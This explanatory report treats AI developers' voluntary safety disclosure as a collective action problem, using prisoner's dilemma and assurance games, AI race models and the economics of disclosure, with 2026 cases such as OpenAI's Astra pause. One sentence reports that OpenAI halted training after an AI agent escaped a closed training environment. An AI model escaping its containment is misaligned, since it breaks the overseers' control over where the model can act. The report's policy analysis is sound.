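# Unilateral safety disclosure as a collective action problem among AI developers

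## What do AI developers disclose about safety, and when is that a collective action problem?

The companies that train large general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are a main source of public information about those models' risks. They run most of the tests, see the accidents first, and largely decide how much to publish. Safety disclosure means anything a developer publishes about the risks of its models, the limits it accepts or its safety plans. In early 2026, most such disclosure was still voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that had published or updated plans for managing severe risks during 2025, and found only a few jurisdictions beginning to turn such practices into law.

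A company that publishes what it will not build may give an advantage to a rival that publishes nothing. If every company reasons this way, all of them may stay silent, even though each would prefer that they all publish. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Whether AI developers face one depends on their incentives, starting with what a company gives up by publishing.

### What developers publish

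Some disclosures, including hazard warnings, only give information and do not by themselves commit the developer to any future action. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that, based on an early evaluation, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

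A published constraint is a public promise that a developer will delay, restrict or stop work under stated conditions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI will "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard" where going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. This condition is rather weak because OpenAI itself judges which risks are unacceptable.

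Developers also publish plans. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives early guidelines for the safety paperwork that OpenAI thinks a developer should have to complete before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The guidelines are based on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, which is already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would codify them. A company that publishes a plan at this stage shows outsiders how it intends to work without yet committing itself.

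### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework combines all of these in one document, which describes how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

A typical framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model could cause severe harm. It lists the safeguards that the developer must have in place once a model reaches that threshold, such as stronger protection against theft of the model or filters on what users can make it do. It also requires the developer to stop if the model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. For its highest risk level, Meta writes that "we will stop development" if it cannot mitigate the risk.

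AI developers' safety frameworks differ in what they include. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. According to METR's lists, six companies' frameworks have all four elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework has safeguards but no thresholds or conditions for halting.

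OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how its Preparedness Framework works in practice. The framework has two thresholds. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release them. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it slowed work on the model and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some weeks later, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to receive that designation.

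So OpenAI acted on a possible danger before confirming it. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pattern in 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that must act whenever it cannot exclude a danger has accepted a far tighter limit than one that must act only on proof, and two frameworks with identical thresholds can differ on this point.

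### The cost of a limit and the cost of announcing it

A safety limit costs a developer money whether or not anyone knows about it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the costs of developing responsibly: staff and resources for testing, slower progress that may lose the company a first-mover advantage, worse performance, and lost revenue from products the company decides not to build.

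By 2026, figures or incidents were public for some of these items. OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company also warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop a customer's task, including tasks unrelated to security (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an AI agent escaped a closed training environment (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

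Even if OpenAI had disclosed none of this, the monitoring would still use the computing power and the paused models would still have stood idle, so these burdens come from the constraints themselves rather than from disclosing them.

Disclosure can hurt a developer only because other people read the document. Economists call the loss a firm suffers when rivals use what it discloses a proprietary cost. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick for shared limits on AI. The scores don't commit OpenAI to anything, but they give competitors a fairly direct measure of how strong its models are, since OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Disclosure can also prompt government action. Axios credits Anthropic's Mythos announcement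 with pushing the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

Publishing a safety limit can also benefit a company in a way that keeping it secret cannot. Askell and colleagues argue that a company which is open about its intentions and actions gives others reason to trust it, which makes them more likely to show restraint in turn.

A company that publishes a limit on its own conduct can be disadvantaged both by following the limit and by disclosing it, and the two disadvantages are easy to confuse. If the company abandons the limit because faster rivals are taking its customers, the limit itself was the problem, and keeping it secret would not have helped. If the company keeps the limit but stops describing it in public, disclosure was the problem. The remedies also differ. A rule that only required every company to publish would spread the disadvantage of disclosure more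 evenly, but would not directly reduce the disadvantage of holding back.

### Two games

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each party believes it is in its own interest not to. They deliberately loosened an older definition by the philosopher Jon Elster, which required that not cooperating be the better choice regardless of what others do. Under their definition, it need only be better given what each party expects others to do. This covers two quite different situations, which simple games can distinguish.

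In this example, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to publish binding limits on their own work, so each payoff below combines what a developer loses by being constrained, what it loses by disclosing, and any benefits that follow. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the actual payoffs.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

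| | B publishes | B does not publish |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A does not publish | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B publishes, A gets 3 by publishing and 4 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by publishing and 1 by staying silent. A therefore does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both stay silent and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had published.

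Trusting B to publish does not give A a reason to publish. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B publishing. Publishing is then worth 3*p* to A, and silence is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Silence is worth exactly 1 more whatever *p* is, even if A is certain that B will publish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) makes the general point that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs.

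The second is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | B publishes | B does not publish |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A does not publish | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A would rather match B. If B publishes, A gets 4 by publishing and 3 by staying silent; if B stays silent, A gets 0 by publishing and 2 by staying silent. Both publishing is stable, and so is neither publishing. Which of the two they reach depends on what each expects:

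- publishing is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- silence is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2
- publishing is worth more when 4*p* > *p* + 2, that is, when *p* > 2/3

That threshold is high because a developer that publishes loses 2 points, compared with staying silent, if its rival stays silent, and gains only 1 if the rival publishes. A developer that gives its rival a 60% chance of publishing expects 2.4 points from publishing and 2.6 from silence. It therefore stays silent, even though it thinks the rival will probably publish and would most like both of them to do so. At 80%, it expects 3.2 from publishing and 2.8 from silence, so it publishes.

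### What each game calls for

In the prisoner's dilemma, A stays silent whatever it expects B to do, so A will publish only if the payoffs change. Suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any developer that does not publish. Staying silent then yields 2 if the other developer publishes and −1 if it doesn't, while publishing still yields 3 and 0, so each developer publishes whatever the other does. The pressure could also come from outside government. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, in a review summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, sort proposed solutions to AI collective action problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community.

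A weaker penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose customers punish a silent developer only if its rival has published, and the penalty is 2 points. Silence then yields 2 if the rival publishes and 1 if it doesn't, while publishing yields 3 and 0 respectively. Publishing is the better choice when *p*, the probability that the rival publishes, is above 1/2.

In the assurance game, the payoffs already favour joint publication, but A lacks a good reason to believe that B will publish too. A binding agreement, an outside inspection, or a record of promises kept could provide one. Changing the payoffs also helps, because A then needs less confidence in B. If publishing alone paid 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Askell and colleagues note that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but only some solutions to a stag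 hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose A publishes first, B can see this, and A cannot take it back. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 3 if it publishes and 4 if it stays silent, so it stays silent and A gets nothing. In the assurance game, B gets 4 if it publishes and 3 if it stays silent, so both developers publish. Unilateral disclosure is therefore a gamble for a developer that is unsure which game its rival is playing.

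In practice, developers interact repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier. Each can reward restraint and retaliate when others don't show it, and Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt for that reason. They also caution that if AI advances very fast, the contest may be closer to a single round, with little time for anyone to retaliate. That caveat looks more important now than it did in 2019. The two-by-two table also leaves out that restraint comes in degrees, that a company can fall short without meaning to, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping its word.

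### Which game developers are in

Askell and colleagues treated whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem, and how bad it would be, as open factual questions. They expected close competition among the leading developers to make the problem worse. They also noted that being first may be worth less than people assume, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and wait for the market and the rules to become clearer.

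It is not settled which table applies, though people in the industry often talk as if it were. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. According to Axios, signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, because in each of them joint restraint beats a free-for-all and the lone restrainer does worst. The games differ in whether a lab would still want to race ahead if it were sure that the others had slowed, which the petition doesn't address. The petition also concerns what labs lose by slowing down, so it is hardly evidence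 about what they lose by disclosing.

OpenAI's own appeals are similarly ambiguous. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards on 30 November 2026. Constantin reports the company's reasoning that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. A company would want rules that bind everyone, itself included, either in a prisoner's dilemma or in an assurance game where it doubted its rivals.

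Conduct is somewhat more informative than appeals, though the best-known case is hard to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) presented this as a standoff. Yet both companies had published at length, and they differed over how much constraint the risks called for. OpenAI accepted more constraint with no assurance that its rival would follow, which is not what either table implies for a developer that expected its rival to carry on. Perhaps OpenAI feared an accident of its own enough to slow down regardless, or felt bound by the framework it had already published. Better evidence would come from a developer that is confident its rivals have published binding limits and must then decide whether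 to publish its own.

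## How could one developer's published limits help its rivals?

In both games, a developer that publishes binding limits alone gets 0, the worst result in the table. This could happen in at least four ways. Rivals may ship products while it waits, or time their releases around the published limits. Customers and staff may leave for less restricted companies. Courts, regulators or critics may hold the developer to promises that its rivals never made. Some of these losses would occur even if the developer kept its limits secret, but others depend on publication.

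### Waiting while rivals ship

Suppose a developer's new model reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready. The developer holds it back, and a rival releases a similar one. Some customers sign up with the rival, build their own software around its model, and then find it expensive to switch. The rival can also use its lead to secure hardware, data and researchers while these are scarce. Askell and colleagues list all of these among the usual advantages of moving first. The rival gains them because the developer is constrained, even if nobody knows why the first model was late.

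The size of the loss depends on how much being first is worth. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can distort the timing of releases in either direction. Companies release too early if first movers gain a lot, and premature release is more likely when their technologies are very similar. But companies may also wait so that a rival runs the experiment for them, and in such a market a developer loses less by waiting.

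Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive across the industry. A drug company that waits for its trial results therefore has little to fear from a competitor that would like to skip the trials. In 2019, they judged that these pressures were weaker for AI companies.

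### Planning around a known limit

A rival can predict roughly when a developer will have to pause if it reads the developer's safety framework and can estimate the developer's progress from test scores or a hazard warning. It can then move a launch forward so that it falls during the pause, or approach customers whom the pause will delay. It could also slow down, since it now has more time.

This route works only if the limit is published or leaked, and the rival believes it and knows how close the developer is to reaching it. Prediction is harder if the threshold is vague or the developer reveals little about its unreleased models. This is probably the most speculative of the four routes.

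### Customers and staff

A safety limit can drive customers away even if it is unpublished, because they notice when a model refuses their requests or arrives late. Publishing the limit may drive them away sooner. A business that reads that its supplier might halt a model under certain conditions may decide not to build on that model, and a rival's sales staff can show the business the relevant page.

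Publishing limits can also attract customers. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers who prefer safer products will pay more for them only if they can tell which products are safer, and that buyers of complex AI systems mostly can't. A published framework gives them something to compare, although they still have to take much of it on trust.

Staff already know the internal rules, so publication gives them little new reason to leave. It matters more to recruits. Some researchers will prefer a company that lets them work on the most capable models without interruption. Others will prefer one that limits such work, and Askell and colleagues note that employees at technology companies have shown they care a great deal about the social effects of what they build.

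### Promises that others can enforce

A developer may publish a condition under which it will stop, then find that stopping is very expensive and carry on or read the condition narrowly. A regulator, investor or journalist can then compare the text with the conduct and accuse the company of misleading people. A silent rival that behaved the same way would have left no text to compare. Precise commitments carry more of this risk, since a numerical threshold is easier to test than a statement that the company takes safety seriously.

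A rule that penalised only broken promises would give companies a reason to promise less, whereas liability for harm applies to a company whether or not it has published safety limits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to build AI with broadly human-level abilities, concludes that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe releases. Such liability reduces what a rival that has published no limits gains by cutting corners on safety.

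### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race in which caution lowers a team's chance of winning. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works, so the risk depends on the winner's safety level and not on the losers'.

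A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the rival prefers to overtake when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at 1 if Δ is at least as large as *e*, and otherwise at Δ/*e*, which falls as its lead shrinks.

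Armstrong and colleagues don't consider published limits, but their model can easily include one. Let the leader's capability be 1.0, the rival's 0.6, and enmity 0.8. Without a limit, the leader chooses safety of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and wins. The rival chooses 0.1, which gives it the same score. The model gives ties to the leader, but the rival would win if the leader were any more careful. Suppose the leader binds itself to total safety, which cuts its score to 0. If it keeps the limit secret, the rival stays at 0.1 and wins easily. If it publishes the limit and the rival believes it, the rival can raise its safety to just under 0.6 and still win, because it needs a score only slightly above 0.

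| Leader's limit | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total safety, secret | Rival | 0.1 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Total safety, published | Rival | about 0.6 | about 40% | about 0.12 | about 0.6 |

The leader's limit makes it lose the race whether or not it publishes that limit. Publication helps the rival a great deal, because the rival can win while taking less risk. The leader also does slightly better than it would with a secret limit, because a disaster would hurt it too. A published limit of 0.5 or less would leave it no worse off. These results assume that the rival believes the limit and that the highest score always wins. They leave out customers, courts and any later rounds. Still, they show that a disclosure can help a rival without hurting the developer that makes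 it.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows its own capability or any other team's, so all teams choose the same safety level, *s*. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. With *n* teams, the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

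If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety, because they are likely to win in any case. A team with capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety is Δ/*e*, as above, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. For two teams with the maximum enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

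| Maximum capability *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A high *μ* means that skill matters more than skimping on safety, so risk decreases down each column. It decreases more slowly when capabilities are public. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. That quickly becomes unlikely as *μ* rises. If capabilities are public, the winner skimps on safety whenever the runner-up is close, however capable they both are, and close finishes remain fairly common.

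Public information can be safer than private information in this model. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

The result concerns information about capabilities. A company's statement that it will stop under certain conditions reveals little about how strong its models are. OpenAI's perplexity scores, or its announcement that Astra was at the Critical level, reveal much more. The result is therefore a reason for caution about one part of safety disclosure, but has no direct bearing on published limits.

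### When luck matters

The assumption that the highest score always wins is important. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a contest in which a lead only improves the odds. If *k* is a competitor's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival with *k′* is e^(*mk*) / (e^(*mk*) + e^(*mk′*)), where e is the mathematical constant. The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6, and more than 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

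Public information is more dangerous than private information only when leads are highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with strong enmity, public information is the safer of the two below about *m* = 6. Cutting corners then no longer guarantees victory to either of two close rivals, so both become much more careful. Competitors that discover they are far apart also have less reason to compete. Risk is still lowest when nobody knows even their own capability, but every AI developer knows something about its own.

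Emery-Xu and colleagues take their historical examples from races between states. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without demonstrating it. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, a public demonstration by a close rival, also sped up the American programme. The researchers match one case to each of four combinations of information and distance between rivals, which illustrates their model but hardly tests it.

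How decisive a lead in AI would be is disputable. Several companies can share a market for years, which suggests a low *m*. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when competitors clearly understand how effort turns into success, such as when a new technology iterates on an existing one. Much of current AI development fits that description fairly well.

### When rivals can respond

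In both of these models, competitors choose a safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end both of their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves so that capability stays level with safety.

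Fudenberg and Koh find three possible outcomes, depending on the risk of disaster:

- If the risk is low, the companies race, and permanent pacing can't last.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable, much as in an assurance game.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and racing isn't.

In one of their intermediate cases, two evenly matched companies would each get 0.400 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing together. If a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then won't slow down, the first company gets 0.340, about 1.5% less than from racing together. The parameters are invented, but the example shows that a failed attempt at restraint needn't be ruinous.

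They then suppose that each company's internal models stay hidden until release, so a company can race in secret and build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Greater transparency about capabilities therefore makes restraint easier here, whereas it can increase the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because companies here can respond to each other. In a single round, a company that learns its rival's capability learns only how much safety it must give up to win. When companies can adjust, each can also catch the other speeding up and retaliate, and this threat keeps both slow. If companies had no time to react, the result from Armstrong and colleagues would be the better guide.

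Researchers also disagree about whether greater danger would encourage restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race that is close to winner-takes-all and finds that a higher catastrophic risk widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy even though they expect to lose by it. This makes sense if a rival is going to deploy regardless, because a company then faces the catastrophe whether or not it holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, so the size of the danger affects its decision. A developer with a clear lead is closer to that situation than one of five evenly matched companies.

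Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that companies may race towards an outcome with negative expected value, in their case once the market exceeds a critical size. They list commitment devices, which let a company bind itself in advance, among the policies that can help in some environments. A published constraint might serve as one if it were hard to withdraw.

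### Conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues set out five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate, each of which corresponds to a term in the calculation behind the two games:

- **High trust:** it thinks the others will probably cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** it expects a lot from mutual cooperation.
- **Low exposure:** it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
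- **Low advantage:** it gains little by failing to reciprocate.
- **Shared downside:** it expects mutual non-cooperation to turn out badly.

Delay, departing customers and broken-promise claims all increase exposure, because they make it worse to be the only company with published limits. Rivals can also time their launches around a known limit, which increases the advantage of not publishing their own. A remedy for exposure may do nothing to reduce that advantage, and vice versa. For example, if the law protected companies from being sued over safety promises made in good faith, exposure would fall, but a rival could still launch while a company paused to comply with its own limits.

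Cooperation depends on what companies believe as well as on the actual payoffs. Askell and colleagues describe how a company that underestimates the risks sees little downside in ignoring its rivals' restraint. More cautious companies then expect to be left on their own, and become less willing to restrain themselves. Correcting a mistaken belief about the danger could therefore improve cooperation without changing any rule. Askell and colleagues also warn that both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves, since a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival a reason to trust it less in return.

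### An experiment with people

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired online participants, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a 100-point prize, or the players split it if they tied.

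The more often a player chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback after winning or tying. A setback wiped out everything that player had earned in the game. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later.

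The researchers then ran exploratory analyses, with no registered predictions, on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people tended to follow their opponent's last move. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent's last move had been Unsafe. This held in every version of the analysis.

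The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without that control). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. Theory doesn't always predict that laggards will be reckless, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

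The experiment's software automatically showed both players each other's previous moves, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so neither chose whether to disclose anything, and neither could announce a limit in advance. Players tended to copy their opponents, which suggests that visible restraint might encourage restraint in return, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates show association, not causation. If a player could have promised to stay Safe, the opponent might have played Safe too, or might have seen a chance to pull ahead.

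## Which developers have reason to stay silent?

Unlike the players in that experiment, who could hide nothing from each other, AI developers choose what to reveal. Economists have studied that choice in other industries since the early 1980s. They first showed that, under some conditions, a company gains nothing by keeping quiet, because its audience assumes the worst about whatever it leaves out. Those conditions rarely all hold for AI developers, and which one fails depends on the developer and on what it might disclose.

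### Why silence can look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may write as much or as little as he likes on the label, but he can't lie. If the label gives no number, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. The seller can therefore do no better than state the true number.

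Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who chooses which of several pieces of data to show. If buyers can tell that he has held something back, they respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that the missing data is very unfavourable. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose AI developers have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and customers pay each developer an amount equal to the score they expect it to have. If only developers with at least 80 publish their scores, the silent ones average 40, so customers pay them 40. Any developer between 40 and 80 then does better by publishing. Once those developers publish, the silent ones average 20, and everyone between 20 and 40 has a reason to publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

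This works only if publishing is free and the audience can check what it reads, knows that the company has something to report, and cares about it. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a claim that a product will make the buyer happy. A score on a hacking test is more like the diamond's weight, because an outside tester with access to the model can repeat the test. A promise to stop development under stated conditions is harder to check, at least until those conditions arise, so customers have less reason to reward a developer for making one or to punish a developer for leaving it out.

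Grossman also considers products whose quality nobody can verify in advance but whose breakdowns everyone can see. Sellers of these products can offer a full warranty, and buyers distrust any seller who offers less. An AI developer could offer a full warranty for ordinary failures, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, so a warranty would be least convincing for the risks that matter most here.

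### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed how a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's Stanford lecture notes, gives a simple version of the argument that fits the example above. Suppose publishing a score costs a developer 15. A developer with a score of 30 then nets 15 by publishing. If everyone below 30 stays silent, the silent developers also average 15, so 30 is the dividing line between publishing and staying silent. Customers can no longer tell a silent developer with a score of 28 from one with a score of 3. If publishing costs 50, even a developer with a perfect score gains nothing by it.

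An AI developer's test results reveal much more about its model's strength than its safety framework does. Proprietary cost is therefore a better excuse for withholding results than for not publishing a framework.

How much a disclosure hurts a company also depends on how its rivals react. Smith suggests the most important question may be whether good news for a company is good or bad for its competitors. If a disclosure shows that the company has an advantage others can't copy, rivals may produce less, so the company has a strong reason to publish. If it shows that the market is more valuable than rivals thought, they may invest more. News of progress in AI could have either effect, depending on how close the rival is.

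Some rivals won't react to a disclosure. Smith summarises a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, in which a company decides whether to release good news that could attract a new competitor. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, the company loses little by publishing. Silence is worthwhile only when the competitor's decision depends on the news. Similarly, an AI developer whose rivals already spend all they can on research may overestimate the harm a disclosure would do to it.

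Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, studied trade secrecy in other industries, using the staggered adoption of a trade secrets law as a natural experiment. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information but volunteered more information of other kinds. If AI developers behave similarly, they may publish long safety documents and still withhold the results that would be most useful to both outsiders and rivals.

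### When outsiders don't know what a company knows

Companies also withhold information that wouldn't affect their future earnings. Dye tried to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). One explanation, which he restates in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), is that buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is withholding something or has nothing to disclose, so a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news.

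Suppose that one developer in four has not tested its model and can't prove that it hasn't. The untested developers would average 50 if someone tested them. The dividing line is now a score of 33. Tested developers below it stay silent, and they average about 17. There are as many of them as there are untested developers, so the silent developers together average 33, which is what a developer on the line would get by publishing. If only one developer in nine is untested, silent low scorers are less likely to be mistaken for untested developers, and the line falls to 25.

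Smith points out that managers in many industries clearly have the information, so disclosure costs are the likelier reason for their silence. The same holds for a leading AI developer's released models, since outsiders know that it tests them. But outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, let alone whether the developer has finished testing it, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals learn of internal capabilities only after a lag. Outsiders can infer very little from silence during that time. A small company with no known testing programme can also stay silent about its released models without arousing much suspicion. It may even prefer not to run a test whose result it would have to explain.

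Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe managers who reveal what they had withheld once investors learn bad news independently, because the truth is not as bad as investors now fear. An independent test or an accident could lead an AI developer to disclose for the same reason.

Penalties for silence can make sellers less likely to disclose. In Dye's 2015 model, sellers must pay damages to buyers if someone later discovers that they withheld information. Over a wide range of conditions, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product when the seller has disclosed nothing about it, which makes silence more attractive. A fixed fine paid to the government would not have this effect, because buyers would not receive the money.

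In all of these models, everyone agrees on what counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how a company can also keep quiet because it is unsure what its audience prefers. This problem is acute for a developer announcing that its model can break into well-defended systems, because security teams may want access, regulators may want to intervene, and rivals may conclude that they are behind.

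### A warning that hints at progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a warning that reaches defenders and a rival at the same time. Laboratory A tests a model and, if it finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning includes proof that the hazard exists but no statement of how advanced A is. Defenders respond by patching software or tightening access. Laboratory B sees whether A has published a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up its research, which Ding calls "pursuit".

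Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning suggests that the developer has made progress. Let *q* be the probability that A is advanced, given that it has found a hazard. "Advanced" means that A has reached a milestone but B could still catch up. If B could not catch up, the news would discourage it rather than encourage it.

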